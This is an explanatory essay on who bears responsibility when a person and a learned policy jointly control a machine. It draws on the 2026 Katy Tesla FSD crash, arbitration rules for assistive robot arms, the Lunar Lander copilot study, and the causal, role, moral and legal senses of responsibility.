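# Who is responsible when a human and a learned policy control an agent together

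## What joint control is and what it means to be responsible

Joint control of a machine means that a person and software both help decide what the machine does. Examples include cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision, robots that steady a surgeon's instrument, and software agents that ask office workers before acting. In many of these systems, the software is now trained on data, so no engineer wrote down what it should do in a given situation. When such a system causes harm, it can be hard to tell how much the person and the software each contributed to the action, and even harder to say who should be held responsible.

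A fatal crash in Katy, Texas, raises both problems. On the evening of June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph speed limit. At the end of the street, where drivers must turn right, the car went straight on, left the road and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside. The driver had switched on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Data from the car indicated that before the crash the driver overrode FSD by pressing the accelerator to 100%. This account comes from *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary notice by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents. When the NTSB published the notice in July, it had not yet determined the probable cause.

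The driver and Tesla disagree about whether the self-driving system was engaged. The driver, who faces a manslaughter charge, said the car was in self-driving mode (ABC News, *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house*, 2026). Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that the system was not engaged at the time because the driver had overridden it (TTNews, 2026). The victim's family has sued both Tesla and the driver (ABC13 Houston, *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph*, 2026).

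The design question is who should have had the final say over the car's speed. Tesla gave it to the driver, who could override the software by pressing the accelerator. A car that refused full throttle on a residential street might have prevented the death, but the same refusal could trap a driver who needs to accelerate out of danger. Who should answer for the death is a separate question. A company might be right to let drivers override its software and still have to pay for a harm that an override made possible.

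### What a learned policy is

In robotics, a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A thermostat follows a simple policy of turning on the heating if the room is below 19 degrees. An engineer wrote that rule, and anyone can read it. A learned policy is one that a system acquires by training. In one common method, imitation learning, engineers collect recordings of people doing a task and adjust a neural network until its outputs resemble what the people did. In another, reinforcement learning, the system tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. Tesla builds FSD around neural networks that it trains on recorded driving, so FSD is a learned policy.

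Training produces a large set of numbers, none of which can be read as an instruction such as "slow down before the junction". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) describes such systems as under-specified because they reach goals without explicit instructions, which makes their outputs less certain than those of ordinary software. Designers are usually held responsible partly because they control what their product does and know what it will do, and training weakens both that control and that knowledge.

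The operator also has a policy, in the sense that a person turns observations into actions. *Hierarchical Planning and Policy Shaping Shared Autonomy for Articulated Robots* (Yousefi, Chen and Sharf, 2023) treats the person and the software as two agents, each with its own policy, that operate a single machine, in this case a timber harvester. After an accident, there is therefore only one set of movements to examine, rather than the two that separate robots working side by side would leave.

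### Four ways to divide control

Under supervisory control, the operator sets a goal, watches, and steps in if necessary. For example, a person might send a robot vacuum cleaner to the kitchen and pick it up when it gets stuck on a rug. The software controls every turn of the wheels. The person influences the robot by choosing the goal and by intervening, but the chance to intervene is of little use if they are not watching or cannot react in time.

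In traded control, the human and the policy take turns. For example, a driver lets the car handle the motorway and takes the wheel again at the exit. Only one party is in control at any moment, so in principle a log of the handovers would show who was driving when something went wrong. The handover itself is the difficult part. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, a 2026 survey by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, describes two common ways to trigger one. Designers can fix in advance which phases of a task need a person, or they can have the robot ask for help when its confidence drops. Fixed phases let people plan their time but call on them more often than necessary. Confidence triggers reduce these unnecessary calls, provided that the robot estimates its own confidence accurately.

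In shared control, which many researchers also call shared autonomy, human input and the machine's output determine the action together. For example, a lane-keeping system nudges the steering wheel while the driver is also turning it. Such a system needs an arbitration rule, which combines the two commands or chooses between them. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a trade-off in setting this rule, since too little machine autonomy leaves the user with a heavy workload and too much can weaken the user's sense of control.

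Yousefi and colleagues sort arbitration rules into two groups. In policy blending, a function mixes separate human and machine commands, often as a weighted average. In policy shaping, the software takes the human command as one of its inputs and issues the only command that reaches the machine. They note that shaping avoids some of blending's faults but takes more computation, and that users in earlier studies reported feeling less comfortable with it, even in some cases where it performed better.

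A small example shows one fault of blending. Suppose a wheelchair is approaching a post. The user steers 20 degrees to the left to go round it, and the learned policy steers 20 degrees to the right. Either command would be safe alone. If the arbitration rule gives each a weight of one half, the result is:

0.5 × (−20°) + 0.5 × (+20°) = 0°

The chair goes straight into the post, a movement that neither party commanded.

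In the fourth arrangement, the person approves or rejects actions that the system proposes. For example, an email assistant drafts a reply and waits for someone to press "send", or a coding agent asks permission before it deletes a folder. The person can veto each step but does not produce it. The value of that veto depends on what the person can see. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, ask whether someone should be responsible for a harmful action when an automated system supplied all the information and also indicated that the action was needed. The person acted, but had no independent way to tell that the action was wrong.

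Real systems do not always stay within one of these categories, and the Katy crash is hard to place. If FSD stopped controlling the car when the driver pressed the accelerator, this was traded control, and the driver had control last. If FSD kept steering while the driver controlled the speed, this was what Hagenow and colleagues call divisible shared control, in which each party controls some of the machine's dimensions. The NTSB's notice does not settle which it was. It describes FSD as engaged at the time of the crash but also as overridden through the accelerator, whereas Elluswamy described it as not engaged. Which type of control it was bears directly on whether the software had any part in the car's failure to turn.

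### From space robots to generative models

Much of the vocabulary comes from work on remotely operated machines. Hagenow and colleagues trace supervisory control to a 1967 proposal by the engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan for settings such as remote manipulation with long time delays. When an operator must wait for each command to arrive and then wait again to see its effect, sending goals works better than steering. The term "shared control" appeared in the early 1970s, while NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was developing a control system for work in space. The first shared-control systems observed the operator's inputs, estimated the intended task, and adjusted the robot's actions to suit. Estimating the task is now called intent inference.

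The term "shared autonomy" appeared nearly twenty years later. An early example was ROTEX, a German space-robot experiment of the early 1990s in which the robot handled fine, touch-guided work such as turning a shaft. Researchers of the time used the term interchangeably with "shared control". Some later writers have tried to distinguish the two, for instance by using "shared control" for systems in which the person sets the level of autonomy and "shared autonomy" for those that adjust it automatically. Hagenow and colleagues treat the terms as synonyms because the ideas overlap so much in practice.

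Meanwhile, the machine's part in joint control has changed. Older systems typically worked from rules that engineers specified, such as a virtual barrier to keep a surgical tool away from healthy tissue, or a list of objects that a user might want to pick up. Around 2020, researchers began to use generative models to translate simple joystick movements into the motion of a robot arm with many joints. More recent work lets people steer large pretrained robot policies with language, a sketched path or a push on the arm. *SAPS* (2026), for example, blends a person's remote control with a pretrained vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Hagenow and colleagues judge that autonomy built on generative models remains brittle in unfamiliar settings, which gives designers a practical reason to keep a person involved.

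There is less evidence about how well these systems work with people than the volume of research suggests. Hagenow and colleagues searched three leading robotics venues for work published from 2020 to 2024, found 405 papers, and kept 195 after screening. Of those, 41 had fewer than two participants, which typically means the researchers ran no user study or only an informal demonstration, sometimes on themselves. Among studies with more than two participants, the median number was 10. Most experiments lasted less than an hour. The most common measure was a questionnaire about workload, and others included tracking error, success rate and completion time.

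The survey left out the main conference on human-robot interaction, where larger user studies may be more common, and some of the small samples consisted of experts such as surgeons, who are hard to recruit. Even so, observing a median of 10 people for less than an hour reveals little about rare failures or how people behave after months of relying on a machine, which are the conditions that lead to fatal accidents. The studies also commonly measured performance and effort, which do not show whether users understood how much of an action was their own.

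### Four senses of responsibility

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about AI accidents often switch between them. Porter and colleagues distinguish four of them, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not the contributor was at fault. Porter and colleagues hold a party causally responsible if its conduct was a cause, even if it was neither the only cause nor the most important one. They count conduct as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the outcome. In the wheelchair example, the user's command, the policy's command and the equal weights all meet this test, because without any one of them the set no longer produces the collision. Douer and Meyer instead treat causal responsibility as a matter of degree, which suits the question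 of how much a person and a machine each contributed to a harm.

Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. A lifeguard has a duty to watch the pool even on a day when nobody swims. Porter and colleagues add that people can assign such duties badly. A duty should be within the holder's power, and they note that it is unrealistic, for example, to expect a person to take over an autonomous vehicle instantly.

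Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of blame or praise. It normally requires having helped cause the outcome, as well as conditions such as knowing what one was doing and being able to do otherwise. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for a harm. Porter and colleagues treat causation as a condition of liability too, but *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes an exception called vicarious responsibility, in which the law can hold one party responsible for what another did. For example, an employer may have to pay for a delivery driver's crash without having contributed to it.

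A learned policy can have only some of these responsibilities. It can be a cause, and engineers can give it a task. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be blameworthy or liable, because no legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons and because such a system cannot choose to act differently. A company can bear all four. Blame and liability for the policy's share of a harm must therefore fall on some person or institution, or on nobody. Philosophers call the last possibility a responsibility gap.

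In the Katy crash, role responsibility is the easiest to assign. Tesla classes FSD (Supervised) as a Level 2 system on SAE International's scale, which means the driver remains fully responsible for driving while the system assists. Causal responsibility falls at least partly on the driver if the pedal data are correct, but whether the software or the car's design also contributed is still open. Moral responsibility depends on facts missing from the NTSB's notice, above all whether the driver pressed the pedal deliberately, by mistake or involuntarily. As for liability, the criminal case concerns only the driver, while the civil suit also names Tesla.

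Someone could be responsible in some of these senses but not others. Suppose that in a similar crash a driver mistakes one pedal for the other, and a court finds that a reasonable design would have limited the car's acceleration. The driver had the duty to control the car and caused the crash, but might deserve little blame, and the manufacturer might have to pay most of the damages. Douer and Meyer are more concerned with the opposite case, in which the law holds an operator fully responsible although the operator had little power to prevent the harm. They explain that an operator may lack the authority to intervene, or may have the authority but face a system too opaque to control. Even an operator with full power to override may make little difference to what happens because of chance events in the machine or its surroundings.

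### Who may have to answer

Negligence is one of two legal ideas that recur in these disputes. A person or company is negligent when they owe someone a duty of care and harm them by taking less care than a reasonable person would in the same position. Negligence concerns conduct, so an injured person can bring a claim against a company that tested its software carelessly as well as against a careless driver.

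Product liability holds manufacturers and sellers liable for the harm that defects in their products cause. In its strict form, the injured person must prove the defect and the harm, but not that anyone was careless. The defect may be in the product's construction, design, or warnings.

Applied to Katy, a negligence claim against the driver would turn on the press of the pedal. A product-liability claim against Tesla would turn on the car, including whether it should have accepted that press at all. Both claims could succeed, since one harm can have several legally responsible parties. In jointly controlled systems the candidates are usually these:

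- the operator, who commands, supervises or approves the system's actions while it runs;
- the developer, who trains the policy and selects the data for it;
- the manufacturer, who builds and sells the machine;
- the deployer, such as a hospital or taxi company, which puts the system to use and often trains its operators;
- whoever chose the arbitration rule.

One company may fill several of these positions. Tesla developed FSD, built the car and decided what the accelerator does while FSD is on. Five different parties might fill them for a rehabilitation robot in a hospital. Porter and colleagues point out that the number of contributors makes it very hard to trace responsibility fairly to any individual.

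The last party on the list is the easiest to overlook, because the choice can look like a technical setting. That party may be an engineer who fixed a weight years earlier, a hospital technician who adjusted the level of assistance, or an operator who selected a mode from a menu. The choice also determines whether a person can stop the machine, so it bears on corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people authorised to order them. In the wheelchair example, the user and the policy each proposed a safe way round the post, and the person who set both weights to one half decided what would happen when they disagreed.

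## A robot arm that infers what its user wants

People with severe motor impairments can steer an assistive robot arm with a joystick. The Kinova Mico, a commercially available arm, can move its gripper along three axes and rotate it around each of them. A two-axis joystick controls only two of these six movements at a time, so the user has to press a button to switch between three modes. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, point out that eating is one of the most important uses for such an arm, but that current users generally do not attempt it because it takes too much effort.

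Software could do some of this work if it had a good estimate of which object the user was reaching for. The system built by Javdani and colleagues estimates the goal from the user's joystick movements instead of asking. They note that many goals, such as the exact place to set down a cup, are hard to specify, and that earlier studies suggested explicit requests make collaboration less effective. The arm's motion then depends on both the user's commands and the system's guess about what the user wants, and either can contribute to an accident.

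### Estimating the goal from joystick inputs

The calculation starts from a model of how a user would act for each possible goal, such as each cup on a table. In the model, a person who wants a particular goal tries to reach it at low cost. Javdani and colleagues wrote the cost function by hand. Each moment far from the goal adds a fixed cost, and within a set distance of the goal that cost shrinks in proportion to the remaining distance. They chose this shape because they had seen users move quickly at first and then slow down to line up the gripper.

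Real users are imprecise, so the model allows for poor inputs but treats them as less likely. The probability of an input falls exponentially with its extra cost, which is how much worse it is than the best input available for that goal:

P(input | goal) ∝ exp(−extra cost)

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability of each goal:

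P(goal | input) = P(input | goal) × P(goal) / [sum of P(input | g) × P(g) over all goals g]

Suppose a red cup stands to the left of the gripper and a blue cup to the right, and the software starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. The user pushes the joystick left. For someone who wants the red cup, this is the best possible input, so its extra cost is 0. For someone who wants the blue cup it wastes effort, and we can set its extra cost at 1. Since exp(0) = 1 and exp(−1) ≈ 0.37, the update is:

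P(red) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0.37 × 0.5) ≈ 0.73

A second push to the left raises the figure to 0.88, and a third raises it to 0.95. A push straight ahead, which is equally useful for either cup, would leave the probabilities unchanged.

The software must not count the arm's own movement as evidence of what the user wants. If it moved the arm towards the red cup because it had rated red the likelier goal, and then treated that movement as a sign that the user wanted red, its confidence would rise without any new input from the user. Javdani and colleagues avoid this by updating only on the joystick inputs. They also assume that the goal stays fixed and that users steer as if the robot were not helping, but some participants in their experiments said they had adjusted their inputs to compensate for what the arm was doing.

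### Blending two commands

Once the software has an estimate of the goal, it needs an arbitration rule. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, gave policy blending, one of the most widely used kinds, a general form:

a = (1 − α)u + αr

Here u is the user's command, r is the robot's command for the most likely goal, and a is the resulting motion. The robot's share, α, lies between 0 and 1 and rises with confidence in the inferred goal. The arm follows only the joystick at α = 0 and only the software at α = 1. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from a user study that the right share depends on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

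Designers choose how quickly α rises with confidence. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) describes two settings from Dragan and Srinivasa's earlier work. In the "aggressive" setting, α jumps to 1 when confidence reaches 0.4. In the "timid" setting, α rises steadily from 0 at a confidence of 0.4 to a maximum of 0.6 at a confidence of 0.8. At a confidence of 0.6, the user therefore keeps 70% of the command in the timid setting and none in the aggressive one. A user who wanted a different object under the aggressive setting could then redirect the arm only by changing the software's estimate of the goal.

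### Choosing one action for several possible goals

Blending of this kind gives little help until the software has settled on a single goal. Javdani and colleagues designed their system to help earlier. It observes the user's command first and then chooses the robot's action that has the lowest expected cost across all the goals:

choose a to minimise: sum over goals g of P(g) × Q_g(x, u, a)

Q_g(x, u, a) is the total cost from now on if g is the true goal, the arm is in position x, the user gives command u and the robot takes action a. If both cups are some way ahead of the gripper, moving forward lowers the cost for either one, so the arm can move forward even when the two cups are equally likely to be the goal.

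This is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of a series of decisions in which a relevant fact is hidden, here the user's goal. Solving it exactly would take far too much computation because the arm has infinitely many possible positions and movements. Javdani and colleagues use an approximation called hindsight optimisation. The software calculates the penalty for each goal as if the true goal were about to be revealed, then averages the penalties, weighted by each goal's current probability.

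The approximation assumes the robot will soon know the user's goal. This is optimistic, since a robot that will soon know the goal can do at least as well as one that has to keep guessing. It also gives the robot no reason to move just to find out what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues consider this acceptable because the user keeps supplying evidence through the joystick, and the simpler calculation lets the system respond 50 times a second.

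Fontaine and Nikolaidis used a search program to generate thousands of simulated scenes and find situations where this design fails. In one failure that surprised them, one bottle stood close behind another. The simulated user steered almost perfectly towards the far bottle, but the arm stopped at the near one and stayed there. Because the cost function falls close to any object, the software had calculated that the near bottle was almost certainly the goal, and its command cancelled out the user's. Pushing the joystick as far as it would go freed the arm, so a real user could eventually have reached the right bottle, but only by working against the robot's commands. The problem disappeared when Fontaine and Nikolaidis changed the cost function so that it no longer fell near objects. Since the simulated user had steered almost perfectly, the error lay in the cost function and in the choices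 of the people who wrote it.

### Two safe commands and one collision

Blending has a more basic weakness. Equal weights sent the wheelchair in the previous section into a post, and many other weights are no safer. Suppose an obstacle stands one unit ahead of the gripper and extends half a unit to each side. Each command has a sideways part and a forward part. The user steers left, (−1, 1), and the robot steers right, (1, 1). The blended motion is:

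a = (1 − α) × (−1, 1) + α × (1, 1) = (2α − 1, 1)

Equal weights give (0, 1), which sends the arm straight into the obstacle. The arm hits it whenever α is between 0.25 and 0.75, a range that includes 0.6, the maximum under the timid setting. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found collisions of this kind in simulation at a weight of 0.6, even when the user steered almost perfectly. They also reproduced some of their simulated failures on a real arm with a person at the joystick.

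*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (Trautman, 2015) describes a dilemma in blending the user's command with the robot's plan. Similar weights can cause a collision. A much larger weight for the robot overrides a user who had chosen a safe route, and a much larger weight for the user leaves them without real help. Trautman traces the problem to information that blending discards. The robot may have found several safe routes, but blending averages only the best one with the user's command.

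Trautman's alternative keeps all the safe routes in the calculation and looks for the best combination of safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. In the example, the robot would probably also have found a slightly longer route to the left, and the arm would take it. Trautman proved that blending is a special case of this method and gives the best answer when the user and the robot each have only one plausible route. Blending is generally worse when either has several. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how well the method works with people.

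Suppose that the collision injures someone. As with the wheelchair, both commands were causes, since removing either would have prevented the collision. But neither was faulty, so an investigator who looked only for a mistake by the user or an error in the robot's plan would find none. Whoever chose the blending rule made the mistake of assuming that the average of two safe movements is safe.

That person could reply that every rule has drawbacks, but this is a weak defence because there are several other ways to keep the user involved. Giving the robot the final say would sometimes override good decisions by the user, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis note that users prefer blending for simple tasks. However, a designer can keep the weighted mixture and add a check that rejects any combined motion that comes too close to an obstacle, or let the software replace a user's command only when it estimates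 that the command is much worse than the alternatives.

*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) trained the arbitration rule itself. The software compares the robot's planned movements for all the possible goals. Training rewards the system for following the user when these movements point in clearly different directions, as they can in front of an obstacle, and for following the robot when they agree. An arm that had learned this rule well would go left in the example, because the user chose left. But Oh and colleagues tested the system only with simulated users.

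Hindsight optimisation can also avoid the collision, but only if someone includes the obstacle in the cost function. Fontaine and Nikolaidis included it for their comparison, and their version avoided the collision. The cost function that Javdani and colleagues used with real people had no term for collisions. In either design, safety near obstacles depends on a decision that someone made before the user touched the joystick. The risk has been known since at least 2015, so a designer who uses plain blending near obstacles today would struggle to argue that such a collision was unforeseeable.

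### How people got on with the two designs

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimisation with blending in two experiments. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics used each system to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. With hindsight optimisation, they were faster and moved the joystick less, but felt less in control. They tended to prefer blending, although the difference was not statistically significant. One participant who had become faster with hindsight optimisation still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

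The joystick recordings help explain the split. Some users who preferred hindsight optimisation let the arm move mostly on its own and made only small corrections. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the arm's movements, which suggests the arm was approaching the object in a way they would not have chosen.

In the second experiment, the task was harder. Participants tried to line up a fork, held by a Mico arm, above one of three bites of food, and the arm then speared the bite automatically. Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 people without disabilities, one of whom could not complete the task. Participants made five attempts with each of four methods: direct joystick control, blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy, in which the software chose the bite.

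Participants succeeded more often with hindsight optimisation than with direct control or blending, though the advantage over blending only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.0498). Success rates did not differ significantly between hindsight optimisation and full autonomy. Full autonomy was the fastest method, followed by hindsight optimisation, while blending was no faster than direct control. Participants felt most in control with direct control, followed by blending, hindsight optimisation and full autonomy. This time, they liked hindsight optimisation more than blending despite feeling less in control, perhaps because the task was difficult enough to make the help worthwhile.

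Blending did badly because it gave little help. For 69% of the execution time, the software was not confident enough about the goal to assist, and it took 29.4 seconds on average to first reach the required confidence. By then users had already done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards. Every bite required that turn, so hindsight optimisation could help with it before the goal was clear.

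The experiment also showed that users could not always correct the arm. The camera sometimes misjudged the position of a bite slightly, and some users managed to fix the error by hand, but hindsight optimisation kept moving the fork back to the wrong place. The software assigned probabilities only to which bite the user wanted and treated the measured positions as correct, so a user could not correct the measurement by pushing the fork towards the bite's true position. Javdani and colleagues suggest that future versions should detect this kind of struggle and reduce the assistance.

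### Whom users blamed for failures

Participants in the feeding study could write comments after using each method. Under full autonomy, eight people failed to spear a bite at least once, and five of them commented on the algorithm's failure. Under direct control, 19 people failed at least once, but only two commented on their own performance. Others said that the system "seemed off for some reason", or blamed the joystick or their view of the plate. Javdani and colleagues report that users of the two shared methods did not blame the system for the algorithm's failures, such as misaligning the fork.

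Taken at face value, this pattern of blame doesn't match what the users and the software each contributed. Users tended to blame the equipment under direct control, when they did all the aligning themselves, but did not blame the software under shared control, when it helped to align the fork. This may be because people who steer part of a movement come to see the whole movement as theirs. If so, users of shared systems might accept blame for errors that the software helped to cause, and their accounts of an accident would be unreliable.

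The evidence for this is weak. The questionnaire did not ask who was responsible for a failure, so the evidence comes only from comments that participants volunteered. Someone who wrote nothing may still have blamed the robot. Javdani and colleagues also do not report how many failures or comments there were for the shared methods, and the worst outcome was a missed piece of food. Other researchers have asked third parties whom they blame when a human and a machine share the driving, but an observer may judge differently from the person at the controls.

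### Newer systems built on pretrained models

Javdani and colleagues had to list the possible goals in advance and write the cost function by hand. Newer systems use large pretrained models to suggest what the user might want, to produce the robot's movements, or both. This makes them useful in many more situations, but the robot's contribution increasingly comes from a learned policy whose behaviour no engineer specified.

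*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, trained on images and text, to infer what the user wants. While the user drives a mobile robot, one model lists plausible tasks from the camera images and a second picks the most likely. The system runs the second model several times in parallel and makes a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. If the user confirms the suggestion by pressing a key, the robot carries out the task alone and then hands control back. This is traded control with an approval step, so nobody has to separate the user's commands from the robot's afterwards. However, the user approves only the task, not the individual movements the robot uses to complete it.

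Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, keep the user involved throughout. A language model proposes goals and revises the list as the situation changes. After the user opens an oven, for example, it might add "put food in the oven". The system then uses the user's joystick inputs to update the probability of each goal by Bayes' rule, much as in the two-cup example. Together, these steps form a particle filter, which tracks something hidden using a changing set of weighted guesses. When one goal's probability passes 0.8, the robot starts to help, but with an α of only 0.1, so that the user can always override it. In the obstacle example, this weight gives (−0.8, 1), and the arm passes safely on the user's side.

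*SAPS*, the system that blends remote control with a pretrained vision-language-action model, does not infer a goal at all. When the user is not touching the controls, the model acts alone. When the user intervenes, one of three rules applies. "Takeover" gives the user full control, "blending" gives each side half, and the "cosine" rule sets the robot's share according to how closely the two commands agree in direction:

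α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 cos θ))

Here θ is the angle between the commands. If they point in opposite directions, α is about 0.002 and the user has almost complete control. In the obstacle example, though, the commands (−1, 1) and (1, 1) are at right angles, so the cosine is 0, α is 0.5, and the arm hits the obstacle. *SAPS* acknowledges this risk for both the blending and cosine rules, and notes that users can escape by steering directly against the robot.

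All the rules based on intent also assume that a robot with a good estimate of the user's goal can achieve it. Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026), in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*, drop that assumption. Their system samples several possible movements from the learned policy and lowers its estimate of the policy's capability if they are widely scattered or jerky. It then multiplies this estimate by its confidence in the goal and uses the product in setting the robot's share of the command. Suppose confidence in the goal is 0.9, estimated capability is 0.2, and the two commands agree in direction. The full rule gives the robot 25% of the command, whereas a version that used only confidence in the goal would give it 92%.

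Genua, Tabasso and colleagues at Amazon (2026) use a different measure of uncertainty in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*. Their system tracks where users look as well as how they move the joystick. The robot's share of control depends on the entropy of the goal probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. With the two cups, the robot's share would be 0 at the start, about 0.16 after one push to the left, 0.47 after two and 0.72 after three. The software also keeps each planned movement a minimum distance from obstacles. Because this limit applies to the final motion, it rules out the (0, 1) that plain blending would produce.

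The main results from the five user studies are as follows.

| Study | Participants | Success with shared control | Success with manual control | What participants rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 13 | 88.9% | 76.4% | Workload, satisfaction |
| *SAPS*, real arm | 13 | 64.3% to 77.4%, depending on the rule | 34.5% | Workload, preference |
| Du and colleagues | 12 | 92% | 83% | Usability, the robot's grasp of the target and task |
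| Fu and colleagues | 12 | Similar to manual control, with less time spent steering | Similar to shared control | Goal inference, assistance, intuitiveness, improvement |
| Genua and colleagues | 20 | Compared only with other shared methods | Not tested | Felt control, predictability, responsiveness, workload |

The choice of arbitration rule made a large difference. In Du and colleagues' study, success fell from 92% to 44% when the rule ignored the policy's capability, and to 10% when the robot always had half the command. Giving the robot half the command worked much better on the real arm in *SAPS*, with a success rate of 64.3%. The studies used different robots, tasks and policies, but their rules also differed, since *SAPS* mixed the commands only while the user was intervening. The learned policy in *SAPS* succeeded only 8.3% of the time alone, so a policy that usually fails by itself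 can still be useful to someone who can correct it.

These studies are small, and the people who designed each system also ran its test. Fu and colleagues compared their method with *SAPS* and with Liu and colleagues' system, and 11 of their 12 participants preferred the new method. Participants complained that *SAPS* "often resisted their inputs" and that the other system kept interrupting with wrong predictions. Few of the studies involved the people assistive arms are meant for. *SAPS* included one man with quadriplegia, who was very experienced with robot arms. Shared control reduced the time he needed, but he preferred to steer the arm himself.

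None of these studies, including those by Javdani and colleagues, measured responsibility. The questionnaires had no items on how much of a movement was the participant's own doing, or who should answer for a failure. Ratings of felt control come closest, but they can be misleading. Genua and colleagues' participants rated their control at 5.65 out of 7 with the new system and 5.80 with one of the older methods, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the average level of autonomy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.68 with the new system and 0.23 with the older one.

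## A learned copilot that can override its pilot

The blending systems in the previous section mix a user's command with the robot's. A machine can instead check each human command and replace any it rates as too poor. Later work of this kind builds on a method from *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), which calls the operator the pilot and the software the copilot.

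The main test was Lunar Lander, a simple video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The player can see the flags. The copilot receives the craft's position, speed and tilt, but not the location of the flags. It can therefore learn to keep the craft steady without help, but it must infer where to land from the player's commands.

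### How the copilot judges a command

The copilot learns by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each available action. An action's value, written Q, is the expected total reward from that moment on if the copilot takes the action, with later rewards counting for less. In the game, the copilot receives penalties for speed and tilt at every step, and at the end it receives a large reward for landing between the flags or a large penalty for crashing.

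A neural network takes in the state of the craft and the pilot's command and produces a value for each action. Reddy and colleagues did not have to supply a list of possible goals, a model of the physics or a model of how pilots behave, all of which the robot arm of Javdani and colleagues needed. Their method does need a lot of training data. In *Shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the work, Reddy (2018) calls the amount of training the method's major weakness, because people operating physical robots would have to sit through it.

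Once the copilot has its values, it discards every action that falls below a threshold and executes the remaining action closest to the pilot's. The rule is:

π_α(a | s̃, aʰ) = δ( a = arg max_{a : Q′(s̃, a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(s̃, a\*)} f(a, aʰ) )

where Q′(s̃, a) = Q(s̃, a) − min_{a′} Q(s̃, a′)

Here s̃ is the state combined with the pilot's input, aʰ is the pilot's action, and a\* is the action with the highest value. The function f measures how similar two actions are, and δ means that the copilot always takes the action the rule selects. The tolerance, α, lies between 0 and 1. A high α favours the human here, unlike in the previous section, where α was the robot's share of the command.

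Q′ is an action's value, rescaled so that the worst action has a value of 0. Without the rescaling, the rule would fail whenever all the values were negative. For example, if the best action had a value of −2 and α were 0.6, the threshold would be 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8, and even the best action would fall below it.

Lunar Lander has six actions, since the player can steer left, right or not at all, with the main engine on or off. In the following invented example, α is 0.6 and the best rescaled value is 10, so the threshold is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The pilot steers left with the engine off.

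| Action | Q | Q′ | Reaches 4? | Parts that match the pilot's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, engine off (the pilot's command) | −9 | 3 | No | 2 |
| Left, engine on | −7 | 5 | Yes | 1 |
| No steering, engine off | −12 | 0 | No | 1 |
| No steering, engine on | −4 | 8 | Yes | 0 |
| Right, engine off | −11 | 1 | No | 1 |
| Right, engine on | −2 | 10 | Yes | 0 |

The pilot's command is worth 3, so the copilot replaces it. The copilot still steers left but turns the engine on. It chooses this over the action worth 10 because this is closer to what the pilot asked for. If the pilot's command had been worth 5, the copilot would have executed it unchanged, even though a better action was available.

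### What the tolerance settles, and who sets it

At α = 1 the threshold is 0, so every action meets it and the pilot's command is always carried out. At α = 0 only the best action meets the threshold, so the copilot always chooses. The pilot can still influence the craft, because the command is one of the inputs the network uses to calculate the values. One simulated pilot in the study only steered towards the landing site and ignored gravity. It did best at α = 0, where its commands served purely as directions.

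The threshold is a fraction of the gap between the worst action and the best, so it does not measure danger in absolute terms. With α = 0.6 and values running from 100.0 to 100.1, the copilot would reject a command with a value of 100.03, even though the difference hardly matters. With values from −1,000 to 0, it would accept a command with a value of −500. The rule also makes no exception for a command to stop. The copilot assigns a value to switching the engine off, as it does to any other action, and can switch the engine back on. The next section takes up the separate problem of when a machine should defer to a person who wants to shut it down.

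Reddy and colleagues note that their method lets users set α directly, but in their study with human players they set it themselves. They chose 0.6 by rule of thumb, to suit the difficulty of the game and the skill of an average player. They also set α to 0 whenever the player was not pressing a key, and added a separate key for deliberately doing nothing, which kept α at 0.6. A player who let go of the controls to coast would therefore have handed control of the craft to the copilot.

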